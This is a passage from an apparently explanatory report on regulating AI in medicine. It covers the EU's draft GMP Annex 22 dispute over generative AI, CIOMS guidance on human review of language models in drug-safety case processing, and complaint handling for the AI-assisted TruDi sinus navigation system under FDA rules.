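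ISPE objects that clause 10.5 demands too much. It fears that reviewing every output would discourage companies from using machine learning, and suggests that automated monitoring could flag anomalies to experts, who would review only when necessary. This would save a great deal of time, but it works only for errors that the monitoring software detects as anomalies, and the software might miss the two defective vials that the model accepts with high confidence.

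### The dispute over generative AI

A language model is unlikely to be used to reject vials, but it could do much of the related paperwork, such as summarising overnight alerts or suggesting why rejects have risen. The draft would bar generative AI, explicitly including large language models, from critical uses. It would also bar models that keep learning in use and models that may give different answers to the same input. Generative AI could still do non-critical work if qualified staff were responsible for making sure that its outputs were suitable.

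Critical and non-critical work are hard to tell apart. If a QA reviewer reads the language model's summary of the night's alerts, sees nothing alarming and does not open the log, it is unclear whether the summary has a direct or only an indirect impact on product quality, since a person made the decision. ISPE complained that the draft never explains "direct impact" and that sorting every use into critical or non-critical oversimplifies risk. It pointed to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact. The drafters also recognize the difficulty. An ISPE article about Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector whose team is working on the annex, describes the terminology around "critical" as one of the main challenges.

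In the draft, the inspectors justify the ban only as a consequence of the rule on deterministic output. Their concerns are clearer from the questions they later put to experts, which EMA lists on *Good manufacturing practice*, its web page for a workshop on the annex. They asked whether safeguards can reliably stop invented data and wrong recommendations, and about high-risk work in which a fault is hard to detect but could seriously affect a patient.

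Variable output alone is a weak reason for a ban. As Drapeau points out, manufacturers already control biological tests that vary by nature, and people vary more than either. He finds stronger reasons in the draft's own controls, several of which fit language models badly:

- A company can't show that its test cases were absent from training data that it has no means of inspecting.
- A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its answer that does not reflect how it reached it.
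- The probability it gives to the next word is no measure of whether the sentence is true, so a threshold for "undecided" may not work.
- A supplier that hosts the model can change it without the manufacturer noticing.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can freeze it. Clause 6.1 lets companies collect test data after training has finished, so they can test the model on deviation reports written after it was frozen. Those reports could not have been in its training data, though very similar ones might have been. The problem with confidence is harder to solve. An inspection model can send a doubtful vial to a person, but a language model may give no sign that its summary has left out an important alert.

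Industry groups want conditions instead of a ban. Before the draft appeared, EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry federation, argued that existing manufacturing rules already provided a way to assess the risks of AI. ISPE wants the annex to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical uses where companies can justify them. It suggests other ways of measuring these models, such as the Brier score, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Lower scores are better, and a model that puts the chance of a defect at 90% scores 0.01 if the vial is defective and 0.81 if it is good. The Brier score could help assess a classifier. ISPE also proposes measuring the coherence of generated text, but a coherent summary can still omit an alert.

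The objections had some effect. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework. According to notes from EMA (2026), the regulators replied that they had no current position on the points industry had raised. The notes list about 1,300 public comments on the annex, while the ISPE article on Alstrup gives 5,600, possibly because the comments were counted differently. One of the main themes of the comments, according to GMP Publishing, was that the guidance should not prohibit particular technologies outright.

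EMA held its Annex 22 workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. On the first day, which was open, experts were to present on six topics, including human oversight and accountability. Every topic leader listed in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) came from an industry association, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session the next day.

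Drapeau doubts that regulators would spend two days on safeguards for a technology they did not intend to reconsider, though he presents this as his own reading. EMA also asked the experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. The final text could therefore permit generative AI in some critical uses and still ban it in others.

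As of early December 2026, neither the report EMA expected from the workshop nor a newer draft of the annex appears to be public. In February, the agency hoped to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. According to ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors' work plan is to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, which is compatible with publication a few months later. A company installing a vial inspection machine has less reason to wait for the final annex than one planning to use a language model, since ISPE's objections to the clauses on testing and monitoring mostly concern how much detail the inspectors should prescribe.

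## Side-effect reports read by language models

The EU's draft annex would keep language models out of critical manufacturing uses, but drug-safety departments follow different rules. EMA accepted in 2024 that drug safety may allow a more flexible approach to AI than other fields, as CIOMS notes in its consensus report. Drug safety is also an obvious place to try language models because much of the work is reading. Companies learn of suspected side effects from letters, call notes, scanned forms and journal articles in many languages, and staff have to turn each report into a standard record.

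### From a letter to a safety signal

In the earlier example, a patient's letter mentioned dizziness from a new tablet and two nights in hospital. At intake, staff check that her letter is a valid report. GSK's safety database, for example, requires an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected GSK product (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024, *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*). Staff then extract the facts from the letter into the record's fields and code them by replacing the patient's words with standard terms, so that "giddy" and "light-headed" are both recorded as dizziness.

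Next, someone decides whether the case is serious. A side effect is serious if it results in death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, disability, a birth defect or another serious medical event, according to the review *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance* (2026). The two nights in hospital make this case serious, so under EU law the company has 15 days to submit it to the authorities instead of 90. A medical reviewer also judges whether the tablet is likely to have caused the reaction (causality). Analysts then look for safety signals across thousands of reports. They might check whether dizziness makes up a larger share of reports about this tablet than of reports about other medicines.

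If the record omits the hospital stay, the case gets the longer deadline, the medical reviewer may have no reason to reopen the letter, and the analysts count the case as mild. CIOMS describes uses of AI at every step of this process, some routine and many experimental.

| Step | What AI does |
|---|---|
| Intake | Screens journals and social media, translates reports, finds duplicates, sorts reports by urgency |
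| Data extraction | Finds facts in free text and enters them in the record |
| Coding | Matches reactions and drug names to standard terms |
| Seriousness | Looks for signs such as a hospital stay |
| Causality | Supports the medical reviewer's judgement |
| Submission and follow-up | Writes case summaries, removes names, drafts letters asking the reporter for details |
| Signal detection | Picks out unusual combinations of drug and reaction for experts to assess |

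Signal detection has used simple statistical programs since the late 1990s. Assessing causality is much harder to automate, partly because experts often disagree about it. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, but only as a proof of concept.

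### Who answers for the system

A company that markets a medicine in the EU must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, or drug-safety monitoring. This person is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety-monitoring system, including any AI in it. The role is different from that of the qualified person who certifies batches. The company also remains legally responsible, and EMA expects it to validate its AI, monitor it and document how it performs.

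CIOMS suggests declaring AI components in the system master file, the document in which an EU company describes its safety system. This is a useful safeguard because a qualified person can hardly take responsibility for an unlisted language model that a supplier added in a routine update.

In January 2026 EMA and FDA published ten joint principles for good AI practice across the life of a medicine, including safety monitoring. Under these principles, AI should be human-centric by design, and companies should assess the whole system, including how people interact with it. The principles are general about human oversight and don't specify how many reports a person has to read. EMA plans to consult in 2027 on question-and-answer guidance, which could be more specific.

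### The governance grid

For now, the CIOMS report has more practical detail. Regulators, companies and academics wrote it together, and it came out on 4 December 2025. Its chapter on human oversight ties the amount of monitoring to the harm an undetected mistake could do. Its chapter on governance has a grid with seven principles, such as human oversight and data privacy, and five phases in the life of an AI system. For each principle in each phase, the company records what it did or where to find the evidence. The table combines the grid's entries on oversight and governance.

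| Phase | Human oversight | Governance | People CIOMS gives as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Consider how people will oversee the AI | Work out how it fits the existing safety system | Drug-safety and AI experts |
| Development | Define the oversight and plan training | Agree on performance indicators | Drug-safety and AI experts, data scientists, IT and ethics specialists |
| Before deployment | Fine-tune the oversight and train staff | Refine the indicators after testing | Drug-safety and AI experts, data scientists, senior management |
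| Just after deployment | Intervene intensively or in targeted areas | Approve measures to reduce risk | Drug-safety and AI experts, IT, data-protection and cybersecurity specialists |
| Routine use | Oversee routinely and adjust as needed | Integrate the AI into the quality system | Drug-safety and AI experts |

A governance body with members from several departments names an accountable person for each phase. Before deployment, a drug-safety expert typically becomes accountable for the AI's results. Once the system is in routine use, the body can hand governance to the process owner, but may have to step in again if a new risk requires a major change or suspension.

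The grid leaves some conflicts for the company to settle. The example roles omit QA, although CIOMS expects QA staff to judge whether the oversight is adequate. CIOMS wants governance to be independent of the business case, but it also wants project sponsors on the governance body so that oversight gets enough money. A sponsor who has promised savings from less review should not have the deciding vote on how much review to keep. CIOMS assigns oversight of the AI components to the system owner in one passage and governance to the process owner in another. In drug safety the process owner is the better choice, because someone can run the software well without knowing why a missed hospital stay matters.

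### A trial with every field checked

One of the CIOMS case studies shows the first phases in practice. An unnamed drug company tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on data extraction. Software put the source documents into a uniform format, and a template listed the facts to find and where they were likely to be. Four experienced professionals then processed cases either by hand or with the fields already filled in by the model. The company estimated that using the model cut processing time by 39%, or about 20 minutes a case.

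Software removed personal details before extraction, and the company locked the model so that it could not learn from new cases. Any new version had to pass tests on a broad set of documents. The intake team checked every extraction, with the relevant passages highlighted in the source, and was accountable for the result, though ultimate accountability stayed with the company.

On average, the model extracted 69.4 fields per case and staff corrected 2.4 of them, or about 3.5%. The error rate may be higher, because an error that the reviewer overlooks counts as a correct field. The correction rate also gives a wrong postcode the same weight as a missing hospital stay. Accuracy varied by source, with the model's output matching the expected answer 85% to 100% of the time for clinical studies and 60% to 100% for patient support programmes.

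At that rate, a reviewer confirms about 28 correct fields for every one that needs changing. CIOMS notes that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. So as the model improves, checking everything becomes more tedious and probably catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. Even a company with plenty of staff therefore has a reason to reconsider full review.

### What a clean sample proves

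CIOMS's central proposal is to start with heavy human review, reduce it while the system performs well and restore it if performance falls. A company can reduce review by checking fewer cases, checking less often or checking in less depth. It should write down its criteria for reducing and tightening review, but CIOMS does not suggest numbers for them.

Suppose a company's classifier labels 10,000 reports a month as non-serious. After some months of rereading all of them, the company switches to a random sample of 300, and reviewers find no serious cases in it. If 1% of the 10,000 were serious, a sample of 300 would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could mean up to 100 serious cases. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives this upper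 limit approximately. The table assumes that each report takes ten minutes to review.

| Reports reread, no errors found | Upper limit on error rate | Serious cases that could be among the 10,000 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 500 |

A single error in the sample of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 160 cases. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious case they read. If they catch only four in five, a sample with no detected errors gives no more assurance than 240 perfectly read reports, and the limit rises to 125 cases. Companies can measure the catch rate by planting known errors, a method described later with the experiments on human reviewers.

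The "at most 1%" figure is the share of reports labelled non-serious that are really serious. The share of serious reports that the classifier misses can be very different. For example, 100 missed reports would be 4% of all serious ones if the classifier correctly labelled another 2,400 as serious, but 20% if it correctly labelled only 400.

Serious cases may be scarce in a random sample, so a company testing a classifier before deployment might look for test cases by searching old reports for the word "hospital". The search would miss a letter containing the words "they kept me in for two nights", and the classifier may miss it too. CIOMS warns that such shortcuts can make a model seem to find more of the target cases than it really does.

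### Who may accept a hundred missed cases?

A data scientist can calculate the limit, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires medical and legal judgement. A hundred missed cases involving old, well-understood painkillers might have added little to what doctors know, but the same number for a medicine launched last month could hide a new danger. CIOMS lists novel substances among the high-risk contexts. It does not specify who may accept a remaining error rate.

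A sensible arrangement would have a safety physician propose a limit for each product group and the qualified person accept or reject it for the EU. QA would check that the sample was random and that reviewers actually read it. The process owner should be involved but not decide alone, because a smaller sample saves them money.

Their agreement would not change the law. The 15-day deadline applies to every serious case, so each one the classifier labels non-serious is likely to be reported late. But manual processing misses serious cases too. If the company has found that 2% of the reports its staff call non-serious are really serious, a classifier with a 1% limit on the same error is an improvement.

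### Putting the reviewers back

When a classifier has missed serious cases, CIOMS's remedy is to have people review everything it labels non-serious, but the company first has to notice the problem. If the error rate rises to 0.5%, a monthly sample of 300 reports still has a 22% chance of containing no serious case. A sample drawn at the end of the month will also find many cases after their deadlines. Rereading 15 reports each working day takes the same effort and finds problems sooner. The company could also track the share of reports that the classifier labels serious, because an unexplained fall may show up before the sample catches a missed case.

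Falling back on full human review takes many more people. The daily sample takes two and a half hours, while rereading all 500 non-serious reports that arrive each working day takes 83 hours, the work of about eleven full-time reviewers. Reviewers must also reread the reports the classifier has processed since its last good check, and a month's worth would take almost 1,700 hours. CIOMS expects automation to shrink the drug-safety workforce and leave it less experienced. A company that has cut its staff to match the smaller sample can't carry out its fallback plan. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, the web page of the group behind the report, warns that automation focused only on efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value that people add.

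CIOMS asks companies to include AI in their business continuity plans. For this classifier, a useful plan would name the people who could return to reviewing, set out how they would stay in practice and specify which products they would review first.

A new model version also calls for more review, with samples chosen to test whatever changed. Bryant (2026), a manager at the safety-software vendor ArisGlobal, argues that a company has to show again that an AI system can be trusted with each new version. If the supplier updates its model every few weeks, a cautious company may never cut back much from full review.

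### When reviewers correct less

A fall in the correction rate can come from a better model or from less attentive reviewers, so it is an unreliable signal for reducing review, even though the company already has the data. Stockton and colleagues want companies to monitor the performance of the "human–AI team", meaning the errors that remain after both have done their work.

To measure this, someone has to reread the original letters without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. In the invented example below, auditors reread 500 cases in January and again in June. Reviewers changed the AI's answer on seriousness in 6% of cases in January and 2% in June.

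| | January | June, if the model improved | June, if reviewers became less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI made | 32 | 11 | 32 |
| Errors the reviewers corrected | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors left in the records | 2 | 1 | 22 |

The correction log looks the same in both versions of June, but in one of them 22 wrong records have gone through. Less review would be reasonable in the other version, but the missed errors are a reason to audit more and to examine workload and training. Telling staff to review more cases could make the problem worse.

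Some clues that are easier to gather can help determine when to audit. If the model has improved, every reviewer should make fewer corrections from the day of the update. Fatigue is more likely to vary between people and grow towards the end of a shift. Corrections may also fall because the incoming reports have become easier, for example because a study with neatly structured forms has started.

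### Guardrails before human review

A company may not want to rely on a reviewer at all for the worst errors. Hakim and colleagues, including researchers from GSK and Harvard, borrowed the medical term "never event" for errors that should be wholly preventable, such as an invented drug name in a safety report. They built automatic checks, or guardrails, around a language model that turned Japanese case reports into English narratives. The figures here are from their 2024 preprint, and *Scientific Reports* published the study in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*.

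Experts compared 210 of the model's translations with human ones that bilingual specialists had checked. They found a drug-name error in 59% of the translations, a side-effect error in 66% and a wrong date or time in 60%. One error was enough for a translation to be counted, and some errors were only misspellings, but about one translation in eight had errors significant enough to affect its interpretation. The model was small and is now badly outdated, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. The study still shows that a good summary score doesn't rule out significant errors, because the model's score on BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality, was in the range considered relatively good.

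The first guardrail used dictionaries to find drug names and side-effect terms in both texts. If a drug name appeared in only one of them, the system would send the case for automatic or human correction. In a random sample of 20 cases, this caught every drug name the model had invented. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, the miss rate could be as high as about 15% by the three-divided-by-n rule. The check could also miss a misspelling if the correct name appeared elsewhere in the translation. For side-effect terms, it found many mismatches even in human translations, so reviewers would face a lot of false alarms.

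A second guardrail looked for documents that did not resemble side-effect reports. Given one genuine report and one unrelated document, it would rank the unrelated one as more unusual about 80% of the time.

The third measured how uncertain the model was about each word, so that reviewers could focus on doubtful passages. But the translations that experts judged clinically accurate tended to have higher uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the model may have been more confident on the cases it was more likely to get wrong. If so, a company that sent people only low-confidence cases would have sent the wrong ones. This result comes from one old model, but it shows why a company should test whether confidence tracks accuracy before using it to choose what people review.

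Hakim and colleagues also give a reason to run guardrails before human review: a reviewer who reads about an invented liver failure and deletes it may later remember it as real.

### Evidence from systems in use

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published error rates for a language model in routine case intake. CIOMS suggests this may be because companies mostly use vendors' systems that nobody has described publicly. *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, by Glaser, Raghu and colleagues, describes how GSK staff want to use language models to reduce the manual work of screening journals. According to the review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, narrow tasks that people can check against a reference, such as detecting labelling errors, are more practical in the near term than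 fully autonomous reasoning about drug safety.

There is also little evidence that companies can safely reduce review. In another CIOMS case study, a drug company and its vendor introduced an AI translation assistant. Within six months, its BLEU score reached the level they associated with a human translator. The Portuguese pilot cut translation effort by about 30%. They extended the system to five more languages, but a human translator still checks every translation.

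At the other extreme, one regulatory agency uses software to remove duplicate reports from its database before analysts look for signals. Duplicates can make a link between a drug and a reaction look stronger than it is, and wrongly removing a genuine report can make it look weaker. In an early study, the software found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biologics, although almost all the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. Later versions did better, and the agency began using the system. It has screened more than 30 million old reports and processes about 8,000 new ones a day.

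Nobody can confirm that many results by hand, which ruled out heavy initial review. Medical reviewers can inspect groups of duplicates when they study a particular set of cases, and the agency plans periodic audits. But when CIOMS published the case study, the agency had no solid quality assurance plan for the system and had not fully assigned the roles for routine use.

Reviewers could reread a random 300 of the reports the software has removed as duplicates and estimate how many were not duplicates. Duplicates the software missed are much harder to find by random sampling. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a one in ten million chance of being a match.

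## Complaints about an AI-assisted surgical device: the TruDi navigation system

In drug safety, companies use AI to read reports about a medicine. A device maker may also have AI inside its product, and when a patient is harmed, someone at the company has to work out whether the AI contributed. The TruDi Navigation System shows how difficult this can be. Surgeons use it in sinus operations to see on a screen where their instruments are inside the patient's head, close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it.

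Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, FDA had received eight reports before the change, seven about malfunctions and one about an injury, and received at least 100 after it. At least 10 patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, and in most of these cases the system had allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Nobody has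 confirmed any of these reports.

Two patients who had strokes after their operations have sued in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

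### Why report counts can't settle the cause

Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four years, roughly a ninefold increase in the yearly rate. If surgeons also did nine times as many operations with TruDi, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. FDA's database can't show whether they did, because it does not record how many procedures surgeons perform with a device. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a different device, lists this among the database's weaknesses, along with underreporting and "stimulated reporting", in which publicity or a lawsuit prompts people to report. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* adds that companies differ in their reporting practices. FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

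Most of these weaknesses could exaggerate the increase, but underreporting could hide injuries, so the reports can't rule out that the AI caused harm either. The two strokes are not independent evidence, because according to the lawsuits the same surgeon performed both operations.

Another difficulty is that the new AI features identify anatomy and plan a path, whereas most of the injury reports concern an instrument's position. A wrong position could come from a faulty sensor, a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, an error in the ordinary software, or the AI. In September 2023 Acclarent began a recall because TruDi could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) attributes this to a software design change and does not mention AI. The fault affected particular curettes used with software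 version 2.3.1, and Acclarent told hospitals to stop using that combination until they had installed version 2.3.2. The possible harms included cerebrospinal fluid leaks and skull base damage, which also appear in the injury reports, but the recall record doesn't link the fault to any particular patient.

The FDA's reports on AI devices are often too incomplete to be useful. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not specify whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, possibly because their makers were unusually diligent in reporting.

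A company with better data can sometimes find the answer. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with how data was displayed. But it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

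### From a remark in the operating theatre to a report

Under FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a complaint can be written, electronic or spoken, and can reach the company through a sales representative, a service engineer, a scientific article or a legal document. A surgeon who tells a sales representative "the tip was a bit off today" has made a complaint, even without using the word, as has a patient who files a lawsuit about the device.

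The company must then decide whether to report the event to FDA under 21 CFR Part 803. It must report if the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The company must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury. FDA presumes that any malfunction will happen again, so a company can't avoid reporting by arguing that it was a one-time fault.

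| Who reports | What | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Reportable event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or events FDA has asked for in writing | FDA | 5 work days |

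The 30 days usually start when any employee learns of the event. One lawsuit alleges that an Acclarent representative was watching the operation when the patient's artery burst. If that is true and the representative was an employee, the company knew the same day. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, the five-day limit can also apply when a company learns from a trend analysis that it needs to act, even if no single event looks alarming.

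A company may decide not to report if a person qualified to make a medical judgment could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm, or that the malfunction would be unlikely to cause serious harm. CustomsMobile's *How do I complete and submit an individual adverse event report?*, which reproduces the regulation, lists physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as examples of people qualified to make that judgment. The company must keep the information that person relied on.

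An injury may have to be reported even if the device worked as designed, because a device can contribute to an injury without malfunctioning, for example if its display is easy to misread. Injuries that result from user error are also reportable, since FDA considers that such errors often reflect problems with the design or labelling. If nobody was seriously harmed and the user's mistake was the only problem, the company need not report the event but should keep the information on file.

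These rules can themselves increase the number of reports. Once a malfunction has contributed to even one serious injury, FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again, and the company has to report later cases even if they hurt nobody, including complaints it might previously have judged harmless. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another such injury, or until the company has valid data showing the risk is remote.

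It may also be unclear which company has to do all this. Acclarent says in court filings that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. FDA's recall record names Acclarent as the recalling firm but Biosense Webster, a different company, as the original applicant for market clearance. Where two companies both have a duty to report, they can ask FDA to let one report for both. They would also be wise to agree on who keeps the software records, because whoever investigates a complaint will need them.

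### Complaint handling since February 2026

A revised US regulation for device makers, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. It takes most of its requirements from ISO 13485, an international standard for their quality systems. Under eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), US law prevails if it conflicts with the standard.

Clause 8.2.2 of the standard requires a company to have documented procedures, with assigned responsibilities, for receiving and investigating complaints, deciding whether to notify regulators and deciding whether to correct the product. If the company does not investigate a complaint, it must record why. The new US regulation drops the previous requirement that a formally designated unit review complaints, so a company has more freedom to divide the work, but it must still define who does what. The new regulation separately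 requires companies to notify FDA of complaints that meet the criteria in Part 803.

FDA added its own requirements for complaint records in section 820.35 of the eCFR, *Control of records*. When a company must report a complaint, decides to investigate it or has investigated it anyway, the company must record the device's name and identifiers, the date it received the complaint, the complainant's contact details, the nature of the complaint, any correction and any reply.

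The list does not mention software versions, although "any other device identification" may cover them. The TruDi recall record lists one device identifier and the two software builds with the fault. An investigator who had only the identifier could not have told whether a hospital was running one of those builds.

Section 820.35 also lets a company skip an investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint and records its justification. With AI, two complaints can look alike but have different causes. Suppose a company finds that a wrong instrument position reported in March came from a badly calibrated tool. In June, after a software update, another surgeon reports the same problem. If staff treat the June complaint as similar, they may miss a fault in the update. A company could avoid this by treating complaints from different software versions as similar only if an engineer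 has confirmed that the relevant part did not change.

### What to save before it disappears

Unlike an ordinary instrument that breaks, an AI error may leave the hospital with nothing to send back. The surgeon remembers that the screen was wrong, but the picture it showed is gone, the software may have been updated since, and the scan may be in the hospital's archive.

An investigator would need:

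- the versions of the software and the model, and the settings in use
- the input, which for TruDi would include the scan, the data matching it to the patient's head and the signals from the instrument
- the output at the time, including the position, anatomy and path on the screen and any warning
- an account of what the surgeon saw and did next

An engineer can use these to run the case again. If the same version reproduces the wrong position, the engineer can switch off the AI feature, or use the last version without it, and compare the results. If the error disappears, that suggests a problem with the AI or with how the rest of the software uses its output. If the error remains, the cause is probably elsewhere, perhaps a poor match between the scan and the head. If the position is correct in every run, the engineer should look for a sensor fault that the saved data did not capture.

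The AI could also be at fault even if the screen showed the instrument in the right place. It could have mislabelled an artery or drawn a path too close to one, and either error could mislead the surgeon. The engineer therefore has to check every output the surgeon saw, not only the one in the complaint.

Companies have a legal reason to keep this data. They must investigate each reportable event and evaluate its cause, and under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, FDA expects them to submit whatever they can learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device. The easiest solution is for the device to save the data automatically, with the hospital's agreement and the patient's privacy protected, because a call to the hospital two weeks later may be too late to recover it.

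FDA's categories don't make up for missing data. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that device naming systems had no AI-specific codes, so its researchers had to screen records partly by hand. Babic and colleagues point out that a model that performs worse for a new group of patients does not fit the usual idea of a malfunction. A company can add its own field for "possible AI contribution", with "unknown" as an option.

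### One complaint, four decisions

Suppose a surgeon phones to say that the screen showed an instrument 4 millimetres from its true position. She noticed the error and finished the operation without the system, and the patient is fine.

| Person | Decides | Should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint clerk | Whether the call is a complaint, and what data to ask the hospital to save | Whether the surgeon or the device was at fault |
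| Clinician | Whether a 4 mm error could seriously injure a patient if it happened again | What caused the error |
| Engineer | What caused the error, and whether the algorithm contributed | Whether the risk to patients is acceptable |
| Regulatory specialist | Whether the event meets the reporting rules, and which time limit applies | The medical judgement |

The clerk's decision is the easiest, but the other decisions depend on it. If the clerk writes "customer needs training" and closes the call, nobody else sees the complaint. The clerk should also record the surgeon's own words, because "the tip jumped" and "the tip was steadily off" may indicate different faults to the engineer.

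The clinician would probably say that 4 mm is enough to injure an artery or puncture the skull base. The regulatory specialist can then prepare a report without waiting for the engineer, who may need months. The company must file what it knows within 30 days and can send a supplemental report when it learns more. The rule applies if the device may have contributed, so waiting for proof that the AI was responsible would be a mistake.

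The engineer needs to understand both the model and the rest of the system. Ideally, someone other than the engineer who built the feature would also judge it. If the engineer finds a fault in the algorithm, the company has to consider every hospital with that version, including those that have not complained.

### When AI sorts the complaints

A company that receives thousands of complaints may want AI to screen incoming messages, pick out the urgent complaints and dismiss messages that are not complaints. Sending a harmless message to a specialist wastes a few minutes, but if the AI dismisses a real complaint, nobody investigates it, FDA may never receive a report, and the complaint is missing from the trend analysis that might have revealed a wider problem.

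The tool should pass a message to a person whenever the chance that it is reportable, multiplied by the harm of missing a reportable complaint, outweighs the effort of reading it. If a company considers missing a reportable complaint 1,000 times as bad as having to read a message, a person should read every message with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reportable. To be 95% confident that the messages the tool dismisses meet that standard on average, the company would have to reread about 3,000 of them and find no errors, by the three-divided-by-n rule used earlier for side-effect reports.

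Few makers of specialised surgical devices have that many messages to test. TruDi was the subject of at least 100 reports in about four years, or around two a month. Even if it generated many more complaints than reports, a person could have read them all. Automatic dismissal makes more sense for a device with very many users, such as a home glucose meter, where the company can also collect enough data to test the dismissals.

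Complaints are especially easy to dismiss wrongly when surgeons blame themselves. Suppose 12 surgeons report in one quarter that the system showed a wrong position, and nine of them add that they probably set it up badly. A tool that files those nine under "training" leaves only three on the trend chart. But if all 12 surgeons made the same mistake, the set-up screen may be at fault.

Simple keyword searches have the opposite weakness. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* sorted reports this way and warns that the search could count an event the report denied, such as "no stroke occurred". For a company sorting complaints, this is the less serious mistake. Language models should handle such sentences better, though there is little published evidence on how well they sort device complaints. *Current challenges and the way forwards* tried automated text analysis on incident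 reports and found it not accurate enough. That task covered several regulators' databases with different terminology, which is probably harder than sorting one company's messages.

FDA's guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025) applies to tools like these, but not to software inside a device such as TruDi. Under the guidance, a company should define what the software is for, consider what would happen if it failed, test it in proportion to that risk and keep a record of the results. The risk is high if a failure could lead to a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.

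The guidance gives automated logging and tracking of complaints as an example of lower risk, and automated trending of data essential to a device's safety as an example of high risk. A tool that dismisses complaints falls between these examples. Even if a vendor describes it as a way of logging complaints, it determines which ones reach the trend analysis, so a company should treat it as high risk unless a person reviews what it dismisses. The lower category seems reasonable if the tool only changes the order in which people read complaints, and they read all of them soon enough to meet the deadlines.

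For high-risk software, the guidance favours more rigorous testing, such as scripted tests with expected results written in advance. A company could test the tool on old complaints that the company had to report, then on altered versions in which the surgeon takes the blame, mentions the injury only in the last line or writes in another language. The company should repeat the tests when the supplier updates the model. The guidance does not set an acceptable error rate, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

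Using AI to read emails probably doesn't delay the start of the 30-day reporting period either. Under the regulation, the 30 days run from when the company receives "or otherwise" becomes aware of the information. FDA's guidance on reporting refers to what employees know, so one could argue that a company does not know about an email that only software has read. But a company would have a weak defence if its software dismissed an email and no employee read it for two months.

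### Recalls soon after authorisation

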